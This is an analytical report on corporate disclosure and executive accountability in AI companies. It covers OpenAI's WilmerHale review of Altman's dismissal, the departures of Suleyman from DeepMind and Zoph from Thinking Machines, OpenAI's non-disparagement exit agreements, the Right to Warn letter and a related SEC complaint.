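| They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond | What a full inquiry would have found |
| They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | What conduct WilmerHale had in mind, and how serious it was |

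Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote on the day the summary came out that it did not explain where the loss of trust came from, which was its main omission.

In their statement of 17 November, the directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. WilmerHale concluded that they had given their real reasons for removing him, which rules out a hidden motive such as a secret safety scare. The finding does not establish that those reasons were correct.

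Four of the six incidents that McCauley later confirmed under oath concerned safety in some way. The finding about safety can still be consistent with her account if the directors thought the models were safe enough but objected to what Altman told them about the reviews. OpenAI's wording suggests more broadly that the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

In March 2024, readers had to take every finding on trust. Outsiders can now check some of the criticism of the old board against Sutskever's testimony. He said he knew of no interviews with the people his memo had named, which supports the finding that the board made no full inquiry.

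### What "did not mandate removal" means

WilmerHale found that the directors were free to dismiss Altman but not required to. This finding concerns only how much choice they had, and it is consistent with very different facts about his conduct.

Suppose Leon, a finance chief, tells his board that the auditors have approved the accounts when they have approved only half. An investigator who confirms this could write that the directors were entitled to dismiss Leon but that his conduct did not mandate removal, since a reprimand might also have been reasonable. The investigator could write the same sentence if the auditors had approved everything and the directors had misunderstood an email, because a board may dismiss an executive it no longer trusts even when its distrust is based on a mistake.

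The conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal does not rule out a finding that he lied to the board. No general rule obliges directors to dismiss an executive who has misled them, and OpenAI did not disclose what standard the lawyers applied. The summary does not support Altman's critics either, because it does not show that WilmerHale confirmed the allegations and the committee then hid the result. The journalists Tong and Tiwary reported at the time that Altman and the company had denied misconduct. If WilmerHale did find some of the accusations false, the lack of a published finding also disadvantages Altman, because he has nothing to cite that clears him.

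Taylor said that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board still included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier. His agreement is some evidence that the investigators told him nothing he thought disqualified Altman. He may also have considered what a second dismissal would do to a company that had nearly collapsed after the first.

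### Why there was no written report

WilmerHale's inquiry produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Farrow and Marantz. For the two years before the article appeared, outsiders could assume that OpenAI was keeping a full report private. Farrow told The Verge that he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that six people involved thought the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency, and that it closed without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity.

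The absence of a report is a matter of fact, and OpenAI's announcement is consistent with it. The announcement says WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and does not mention a report. The six people's claim about what Taylor and Summers intended is an inference. Techzine does not name the six or explain how they knew this, and some of them may have been unhappy with the outcome.

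Farrow contrasted the review with WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and WorldCom. Those investigations led to published reports hundreds of pages long, which shows that the firm can write such a report when its client wants one. But Enron and WorldCom were public companies whose shareholders had lost large sums, while OpenAI was privately held and nobody had shown that a crime had taken place.

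It is also unclear who heard the findings. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought the claim appeared to be untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned briefings only to the committee. Summers left the board in November 2025, so if the unnamed source is right, Taylor may be the only current director who heard the findings from WilmerHale.

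The committee can reasonably be defended. OpenAI says it gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and many employees and former directors cooperated. Taylor and Summers had to decide whether Altman should stay, and two people can decide that after careful briefings, without a written report. They were also right to worry about litigation. Musk sued in 2024, and *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal. Musk's lawyers would have asked for any WilmerHale report.

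These are good reasons not to publish a report, but weaker reasons not to write one. OpenAI could have claimed privilege over a confidential report to the board, and the whole board could have read it. The new directors would be overseeing Altman, and they needed to know which complaints the investigators had upheld to recognise the same conduct if it happened again.

### The review in court

OpenAI published the review's conclusions without the evidence behind them, and this became a problem at Musk's trial. In February 2026 Musk asked the judge to keep the review from the jury. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he argued OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his ability to examine the inquiry's scope or independence. He feared that jurors would rely on the law firm's reputation instead of judging the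 facts. He also objected to what his lawyers called selective privilege disclosures, in which a company reveals the conclusions it likes and uses privilege to withhold the rest.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely granted the request. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation that OpenAI relied on, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results.

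Gonzalez Rogers did not find that the review was biased or careless, and a full report might also have been excluded as hearsay. But the jury had to judge Altman's honesty from witnesses and documents without the review, the only inquiry that had examined the dismissal from all sides.

### What a publishable report would contain

A useful public report would list the allegations that the investigators examined. For each one, it would state whether they found it true, false or unproven, what kind of evidence they had, and how Altman answered it. It would also give the scope of the inquiry, how sure the investigators had to be to uphold an allegation, and whether any important witness had refused to speak.

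Removing names would not always have protected the witnesses. Only Murati and Kwon could speak firsthand about the GPT-4 Turbo advice, so any detailed finding on that episode would have identified them both. The investigators could have grouped it with similar complaints and reported, for example, whether they found that Altman had misquoted colleagues to one another, and how many people with firsthand knowledge said he had. They could have given the directors the details in a confidential version, and let witnesses check the passages based on their evidence before publication for anything that would identify them.

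The directors had firsthand knowledge of three other complaints, about the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund and the GPT-4 approvals, and WilmerHale could have checked them against board emails and the safety board's records. Publishing findings on these complaints would not have exposed any employee, so concern for witnesses cannot explain why OpenAI published nothing about them.

Privilege is harder to deal with. Even if a law firm publishes the facts in one document and keeps its legal advice in a separate confidential one, a court might decide that publishing facts from an interview entitles the other side in a lawsuit to the notes of that interview. Some companies accept the risk. Covington & Burling published a civil rights audit of Starbucks after accusations of racial bias, as Bloomberg Law noted while the OpenAI inquiry was still running. An audit of a company's practices is easier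 to publish than an inquiry into whether one man lied to his colleagues, because the audit rarely depends on what two or three identifiable people heard.

### The anonymous hotline

Alongside the review's results, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, additional board committees and a whistleblower hotline that all employees and contractors could use anonymously. Tong and Tiwary pointed out that the board gave few details of the changes. The announcement did not specify who would read the hotline reports or whether a complaint about the chief executive would go straight to independent directors.

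Anonymity protects an engineer who reports a forged test result that fifty people could have seen. It would have protected Murati much less in 2023, because Altman would have recognised his own conversations with her.

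## Executive departures at DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab

OpenAI's 800-word announcement of the WilmerHale findings left out a great deal, but companies may disclose even less when an executive leaves without a lawsuit or a published inquiry. Outsiders may get only a sentence or two from the company and have to piece together the rest from anonymous accounts. This happened in 2019, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the Google-owned London lab DeepMind, went on leave and did not return. It happened again in January 2026, when Barret Zoph lost his job as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Mira Murati co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

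### Mustafa Suleyman's leave from DeepMind

Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied division, which looked for practical uses for the lab's research. News of his leave broke on 21 August 2019. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) quoted a DeepMind spokeswoman who said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". She gave no reason for the leave, and Suleyman did not answer the reporters' emails. DeepMind called the decision mutual and expected him back by the end of the year, according to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019).

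Turner and Bergen linked the leave to controversy over projects Suleyman had led. An obvious candidate was a health app. Britain's privacy regulator had found in 2017 that a London hospital illegally gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records for the app, and Suleyman had since lost day-to-day control of the health unit. In *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave* (2019), Sifted asked whether DeepMind had fallen out with Google. Both explanations were plausible, and neither concerned how he treated his staff.

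On 5 December, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that Suleyman was moving to Google but did not specify his role. BusinessLIVE's *Deepmind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set for role at Google* (2019) covered the announcement and still attributed his leave to the controversy over his projects.

The complaints became public in January 2021, 17 months after the first report. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after staff complained that he bullied them. Google and DeepMind gave CNBC a joint statement the next day, which appears in The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. The companies confirmed that people had raised concerns about his management style and that an external lawyer had helped investigate them. They said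 that, as a result, he had undertaken training and was not managing large teams. They would not disclose the lawyer's conclusions, and DeepMind's spokesperson said it would be inappropriate to comment on confidential employee processes.

Suleyman told the *Journal* he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times "not constructive". He apologised "unequivocally" to those affected.

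Within about a day, both the companies and Suleyman had accepted the main points of the anonymous claims. What he had done remained unclear. The companies' statement referred to his "management style", which could mean setting impossible deadlines or shouting at people in meetings. In August 2021 Insider reported years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) relays Insider's report that at least two incidents led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Suleyman later said that he had "really screwed up" and had been too "demanding and pretty relentless", according to Fortune (2022). People rarely invent such faults, so the admission is credible, but he was describing excessive pressure, not humiliation.

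One named source, Eileen Burbidge, defended Suleyman. Burbidge, a venture capitalist who had sat on the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, told CNBC that she welcomed his apology and, from her own dealings with him, was still "a big fan". Her account is compatible with the complaints, since an executive may treat outside reviewers better than his own staff. An unnamed source told CNBC that several complaints about Suleyman had gone to a member of the same panel. If so, staff had taken a personnel problem to an outsider whose job was to monitor health projects.

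Fear of management may explain why. Matt Whaley, an officer of the trade union Unite, had advised DeepMind staff on bullying and harassment. He told the columnist Parmy Olson that they were more afraid of repercussions than staff at other technology firms, and felt "management would be backed up no matter what". DeepMind declined to comment. Whaley's account was second-hand, and people who consult a union about bullying are not typical of a workforce. Olson cites Suleyman's case as one that would not have reassured DeepMind staff. Tech Brew called his move to Google a promotion, while the companies described his job there as an "individual contributor" role on AI policy. Employees who had not seen the lawyer's findings could not tell whether Google had penalised or rewarded him.

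### Barret Zoph's dismissal from Thinking Machines Lab

Zoph's departure drew conflicting explanations within hours. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reports that on the evening of 14 January 2026 Murati posted on X, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph", and named Soumith Chintala the new chief technology officer. She gave no reason. An hour later, according to The Information, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, posted that OpenAI had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) quotes her as saying that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks".

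The journalist Kylie Robison of Core Memory reported that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Wired then published a more specific allegation, and Simo sent OpenAI's staff a memo defending the hire. Kahn and Goldman (2026) asked Zoph and both companies about it for *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, but none would respond on the record. Later that month, Zoph responded in a statement to the *Wall Street Journal* that The Independent (2026) reprinted.

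| Date in 2026 | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Zoph told Murati he was considering leaving | A document: Simo's memo of 14 January |
| 12 January | Zoph and two others asked for him to have more say in decisions, and Murati asked why he had not been doing his job | Anonymous sources, through the *Journal* |
| 14 January | Thinking Machines and Zoph had parted ways | A named person: Murati, in public |
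| 14 January | Murati told staff that the reason was "unethical conduct" | Anonymous sources: two for Robison, one for The Information |
| 14 January | Zoph faced an accusation of giving confidential information to competitors | One anonymous source, through Wired |
| 14 January | OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns | A document: Simo's memo |
| Later in January | The company never cited performance or unethical conduct to Zoph as the reason for dismissing him | A named person: Zoph, to the *Journal* |

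The best-supported anonymous claim is that Murati told her staff about unethical conduct. Robison and The Information each had sources for it, and the *Journal* reported an internal statement in which she raised problems with Zoph's performance and conduct. But these sources may all have heard or read the same announcement. They are good evidence of what Murati said, but they don't add evidence that it was true.

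The allegation about confidential information is much weaker, because it came from one unnamed person and changed slightly as other outlets repeated it. The financial site Finviz reported that Wired's source said Zoph "was accused of" sharing information with rival firms, which could be true even if the accusation was false. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* reported the source as claiming that he did share it. The Decoder also called OpenAI the "obvious candidate" to have received the information, but offered no evidence for this guess.

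Wired saw Simo's memo, but Simo did not witness everything in it. She presumably learned what Zoph had told Murati from Zoph himself. She wrote of the alleged misconduct, "We do not share these concerns," which might mean that OpenAI had investigated and found nothing, or that it knew what had happened and did not mind. Simo was also defending a hire that she said had taken weeks to arrange.

Zoph said Thinking Machines had dismissed him "only after it learned I would be leaving", had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and that "any suggestion otherwise is false and defamatory". His denial concerned what the company had told him, and Murati could have given her staff a different reason. In that case, his statement and the leaked accounts of what she told staff would both be accurate. A dismissal letter, if he received one, might show whether he was right about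 the stated reason, but not whether he had done anything wrong.

The accounts of 12 January may also be compatible. If Zoph asked for more authority and said he might leave, and Murati replied that he had not been doing his job, each side could truthfully report only the part that helped it. Zoph disputed the criticism of his work, telling the *Journal* that he had spent two months as an individual contributor, which he said was common for managers, and had taken part in several projects. The *Journal*'s anonymous sources gave further reasons for the dismissal, some personal, but The Independent's summary of their account does not mention leaked information. Readers could therefore understand "unethical conduct" quite differently depending on which source they believed.

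Both companies had money at stake. Thinking Machines had recently been in talks to raise funds at a valuation of about $50 billion, and several of its investors told The Information that the announcement had completely surprised them. They would probably be less alarmed to hear that Murati had removed an executive for misconduct than that a competitor had lured him away. OpenAI wanted its new manager to arrive with a clean reputation. A former OpenAI researcher, also unnamed, told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt the startup's fundraising. Money could explain why several people left for OpenAI, but not why Murati dismissed one of them first.

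### Why a company can say so little

No general rule requires private companies to tell the public why an executive left. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must announce the departure of their most senior officers, but they usually do not have to give a reason. Thinking Machines was privately held, and Suleyman ran a division of a subsidiary.

Companies also have legal reasons to stay quiet. DeepMind cited privacy. A file on a bullying complaint contains information about both the complainants and the accused, and British data protection law limits what an employer may do with it.

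Zoph's statement pointed to the danger of defamation. A company that publicly accuses a former executive of misconduct may have to defend the accusation in court. In England, a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. In US disputes of public interest, the person suing generally has to prove that the statement was false, but even a successful defence is expensive. Employers tend to have more legal protection when they tell staff something the staff have a legitimate interest in knowing than when they tell the public, which may be why Murati reportedly said more to her employees than she did on X. "Parted ways" was a safe phrase because it is true of both a resignation and a dismissal.

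A confidential settlement can stop both sides from discussing a complaint. Suppose Marta complains that a founder humiliated her in front of her team, and the company pays her to settle the claim. If both promise confidentiality, the company can no longer publish what it found, and Marta can't correct a newspaper that gets the story wrong. If Insider's report was right, there were at least two confidential settlements at DeepMind, and the people who knew most about those incidents may not have been free to describe them.

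These are good reasons to withhold names and evidence, but they do not explain why DeepMind said nothing about the complaints in 2019. The 2021 joint statement confirmed the complaints, the lawyer's involvement and the consequences for Suleyman without identifying the complainants. DeepMind could probably have published something similar when it announced his move to Google. By Olson's account, he was removed from management shortly after the outside law firm's investigation, so by December there was probably no unfinished inquiry to protect. Publicity would have hurt Suleyman, who might fairly have asked for a chance to change first, but the companies' silence left readers with the theory about health data for more than a year.

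Insiders often speak anonymously when a company keeps quiet, and readers cannot judge what they saw or stood to gain. The accused executive is also at a disadvantage. Zoph could deny that the company had given him a reason, but he could hardly disprove an accusation that nobody had made publicly and in detail.

Murati was herself seeking information when OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023. In a June 2026 interview, reported in The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, she said that in hindsight she would have pushed harder for information and transparency at the time. Asked about the departures from her own company, she said that building a new lab compresses years of normal upheaval into months. Her caution is understandable after Zoph used the word "defamatory", but her answer gave the public no more explanation than her January post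 had.

### What later jobs reveal

Zoph left OpenAI again on 19 June 2026. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) found no public explanation and cautioned that the earlier allegations had not been proven to be the reason. That same week, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) said he had left Thinking Machines over "alleged misconduct". In August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* said only that he had "left" Thinking Machines. These accounts could give readers very different impressions of his record, although no new evidence about the January dismissal had emerged in between.

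Zoph's new job is weak evidence that the allegations were false. Google could question him and people who had worked with him, which newspaper readers could not do. But very few researchers have trained a leading AI model from start to finish, so a company that wants to hire one has a strong incentive to accept a reassuring answer. Suleyman's later career is no better evidence, since he took a senior job at Microsoft after publicly apologising for how he had managed people. Former employers are often as guarded with recruiters as with the press, and many will confirm little beyond a person's job title and dates of employment.

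## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees often had a contractual reason not to criticise the company or its executives. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise, with no end date, not to do so, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. They also had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders could not tell that a contract might explain why former staff rarely complained about OpenAI's leaders.

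Departing employees who refused to sign could lose a lot of money. Business Insider reported that OpenAI paid a flat base salary of $300,000 and granted each employee about $500,000 a year in profit participation units, a form of equity. Employees tended to regard vested units as their own property, like wages already paid. But OpenAI was not publicly traded, so they could turn units into cash only through tender offers, occasional sales that the company organised. OpenAI could threaten to cancel a departing employee's units or to exclude the employee from these sales.

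### What departing employees had to sign

A set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) begins with a letter from Diane Yoon, who ran its people department, and Jason Kwon, then its general counsel. The letter gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign "a release of claims agreement" if they wanted to keep them. The General Release that came with the letter had 25 numbered sections and went much further than a promise not to sue, which is probably what an employee would have expected if they had read that phrase when they joined the company.

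| Section | What the employee agreed to | Effect on someone who had seen an executive misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To keep their vested units as the only payment for signing | Signing earned nothing new and only avoided a loss |
| 6 | To give up every legal claim that the law allows people to waive, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing | They could not bring a lawsuit that might force out documents |
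| 10 | To keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family | They could not explain their silence |
| 11 | To pay damages for a breach, plus OpenAI's legal costs, and to risk losing the equity after all | The threat continued after they signed |
| 12 | To keep "proprietary information" secret, including policies, staffing and practices | They could not offer evidence from inside the company |
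| 14 | To make no disparaging statement "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" | They could not criticise the chief executive, even from public facts |
| 20 | To take disputes to private arbitration | No open court would hear the case |

Section 14 covered statements about OpenAI's officers, directors and employees as well as the company. It listed "disparaging" separately from "defamatory" and made no exception for true statements. It allowed employees to exercise labour rights they could not legally waive and to obey a court or government order, but they had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly of any such order.

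The same section forbade employees to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, interpreted this as banning almost anything that might damage the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. The post's writers said they were not confident he was wrong. An employee deciding whether to sign would have faced the same doubt, with a large part of their savings at stake.

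Departing employees also had little time to review the terms. The letter allowed 60 days, but under section 24 the release became void if the employee did not sign within seven. The journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the documents for Vox. She found that when one employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Yet in section 9, employees affirmed that they were signing without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

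OpenAI might have struggled to enforce the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. It could have answered that the original grants made the units conditional on a release, but a release is a promise not to sue, which is very different from a lifelong promise not to criticise. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Still, a former employee could find out whether the ban on criticism was enforceable only by breaking it, and would then face arbitration in which the loser would generally pay both sides' legal fees.

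### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", according to a *New York Times* story that the NZ Herald republished. He refused to sign the exit papers, risking vested equity he valued at roughly $1.7 million.

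In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo put the equity at 85% or more of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

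Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, within days of the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her observation that people were speculating about the resignations because "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". She attributed this silence to the exit agreement. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she reported that the agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life and that even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Kokotajlo could discuss the terms because he had not accepted them. Piper's second article, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, some of them from former employees who took a bigger risk than he had.

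The next month Kokotajlo, now free to speak, described OpenAI's leadership to the *New York Times*. He said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. This was a firsthand account, but it is clearer evidence of a disagreement about priorities than of dishonesty. He also said he had been told that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft's spokesperson disputed this at the time, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

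Kokotajlo's account of the incident in India was secondhand, but the former director Tasha McCauley later confirmed under oath that it was one of the reasons for dismissing Altman. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, published three months before Kokotajlo spoke, mentioned no such incident.

### What Altman and OpenAI said

On 18 May Altman posted that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He said the old exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

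Piper's second article cast doubt on these explanations. Kwon had signed the letter in which a single plain sentence warned leavers that they would lose their units if they did not sign the release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release itself for OpenAI. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. According to Vox, leavers who did not sign a release within 60 days lost their vested units under those papers. The papers also let the company reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and choose who could take part in share sales.

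Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but his statement could still be true, because chief executives sign long legal documents prepared by lawyers and he may not have read or remembered every clause. It is harder to believe that nobody senior knew about the demand, since the company had been sending it out for years. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the documents he had signed. Kwon apologised for the distress and said the company was working to fix the problem.

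The claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity is more credible. Piper reported threats to cancel units but no actual cancellations. However, a company seldom needs to carry out such a threat if nearly everyone signs.

One former employee who consulted a lawyer instead of signing received a different threat. Under new documents, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. He would have kept his units but had no practical way to sell them, so Altman's assurance about vested equity would still have been literally true. Asked about this, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect that to change.

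The spokesperson's answer was about price, but former employees were at a disadvantage in other ways. CNBC (2024) reported that they typically sold months after current staff did. In at least two rounds, they could sell only $2 million worth of units, while current staff could sell $10 million, according to documents described in a later CNBC (2024) report. Fortune (2024) added that earlier rounds had penalised people who had joined competitors.

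### What OpenAI withdrew

In its statement to Vox, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

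The exception for mutual clauses matters for information about executives. A departing senior executive is more likely than an engineer to have worked closely with the chief executive, and may also have the bargaining power, which engineers rarely have, to make the company promise not to criticise them in return. Piper later wrote that Sutskever's agreement was mutual.

Some releases were also less complete than they looked. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who later led research at METR, a group that tests AI models, described hers in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. OpenAI had emailed her to say that it would release her from the non-disparagement clause in her exit agreement and did not "intend to enforce" similar terms elsewhere. She was unsure of the email's legal status, because the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. Another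 former employee noticed that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he could not say he had been released without revealing that the agreement existed. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed.

The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreements, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. It suggested that OpenAI may not have contacted everyone. Piper disagreed, saying that most people who received the email had not commented publicly. She added that people who left before 2019 did not reliably receive the email but could obtain a release by asking.

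Former staff still worried about access to share sales, and OpenAI changed those rules in June. It said current and former employees would take part equally in its annual tender offers. According to CNBC, it also backed away from a term that some people feared would let it force them to sell their shares back. Former employees seem to have kept their access. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August 2025 that current and former staff planned to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

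### What silence is worth as evidence

When a senior employee leaves and says nothing against the chief executive, outsiders may take the silence as a mildly good sign. A ban on criticism makes this inference unreliable, as an invented example shows.

Karl, a finance director, resigns. Ines, a reporter, thinks there is a 30% chance that Karl's chief executive has been misleading the board. If so, she expects a leaver in Karl's position to criticise the chief executive publicly 60% of the time. If not, she expects criticism 10% of the time, since some people leave with a grudge. If Karl has signed a ban on criticism, those rates fall to 5% and 2%. Karl says nothing in either case, with or without the ban.

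Imagine 1,000 companies like this one, with misconduct at 300 and none at 700.

| | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, and Karl is silent | 40% of 300 = 120 | 95% of 300 = 285 |
| No misconduct, and Karl is silent | 90% of 700 = 630 | 98% of 700 = 686 |
| All companies where Karl is silent | 750 | 971 |
| Chance of misconduct, given silence | 120 ÷ 750 = 16% | 285 ÷ 971 = about 29% |

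Karl's silence should lower Ines's estimate from 30% to 16% without a ban, but only to about 29% with one, in which case she learns almost nothing from it. The ban also hurts an honest chief executive, because it stops his former colleagues' silence from counting in his favour.

Ines does worse still if she doesn't know about the ban, because she will lower her estimate to 16% when it should stay near 29%. Her error grows with each silent departure. If three people leave and all stay silent, each deciding independently, she will put the chance of misconduct at about 4%, while someone who knew about the bans would put it at 28%. OpenAI's secrecy clause left outsiders in the same position as Ines.

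*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a partial remedy in which every former employee free of the ban would say so publicly. Readers could then give more weight to the silence of people they knew were free to speak. Its main concern was former staff who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, some of them at the US and UK government AI safety institutes. One commenter objected that people in those jobs already avoid criticising particular companies so they don't seem partisan. Another replied that a hidden personal incentive to stay silent is a serious problem if they do need to speak.

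The rates in the example are invented, and Barnes's experience suggests that a real ban may have less effect. She said fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought researchers kept quiet more because of confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics or their friends, and a wish to look like neutral experts. If she is right, many departing employees would have kept quiet without the ban, so their silence was never very informative. But Barnes is one person, and she thought signing had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements.

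Barnes also pointed out that any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company would breach their confidentiality agreement anyway. OpenAI's changes in May 2024 left those agreements in force, so former employees could now share their opinion of Altman but not the inside evidence behind it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing people from the ban, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to loosen confidentiality as well. Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that they feared retaliation.

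The letter argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, since governments did not yet oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated (a gap that later statutes have partly filled). It asked companies to accept four principles:

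1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise these concerns publicly, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.
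4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth is the most contentious because it would sometimes let employees break a promise of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it first. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company would hardly want each employee to decide that alone, but few employees would trust the company to decide it.

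OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. But a hotline run by the company would not satisfy the second principle, which also called for a way to raise concerns anonymously with regulators and an independent body.

All four principles concern risks from AI, so they would cover only some information about executives. An employee could rely on them to report that a chief executive had falsely told the board that a model had passed a safety review. They probably would not cover a report that he had promised the same job to two deputies, even though directors might learn just as much about his honesty from it.

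### The complaint to the SEC

By July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC, which enforces investor protection laws, about OpenAI's agreements. They then sent a letter, dated 1 July, to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to reporters, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

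The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to obstruct direct communication with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication. The rule applied to OpenAI even though its shares did not trade publicly, and an employee who believed the company had misled its investors would have had a reason to rely on it.

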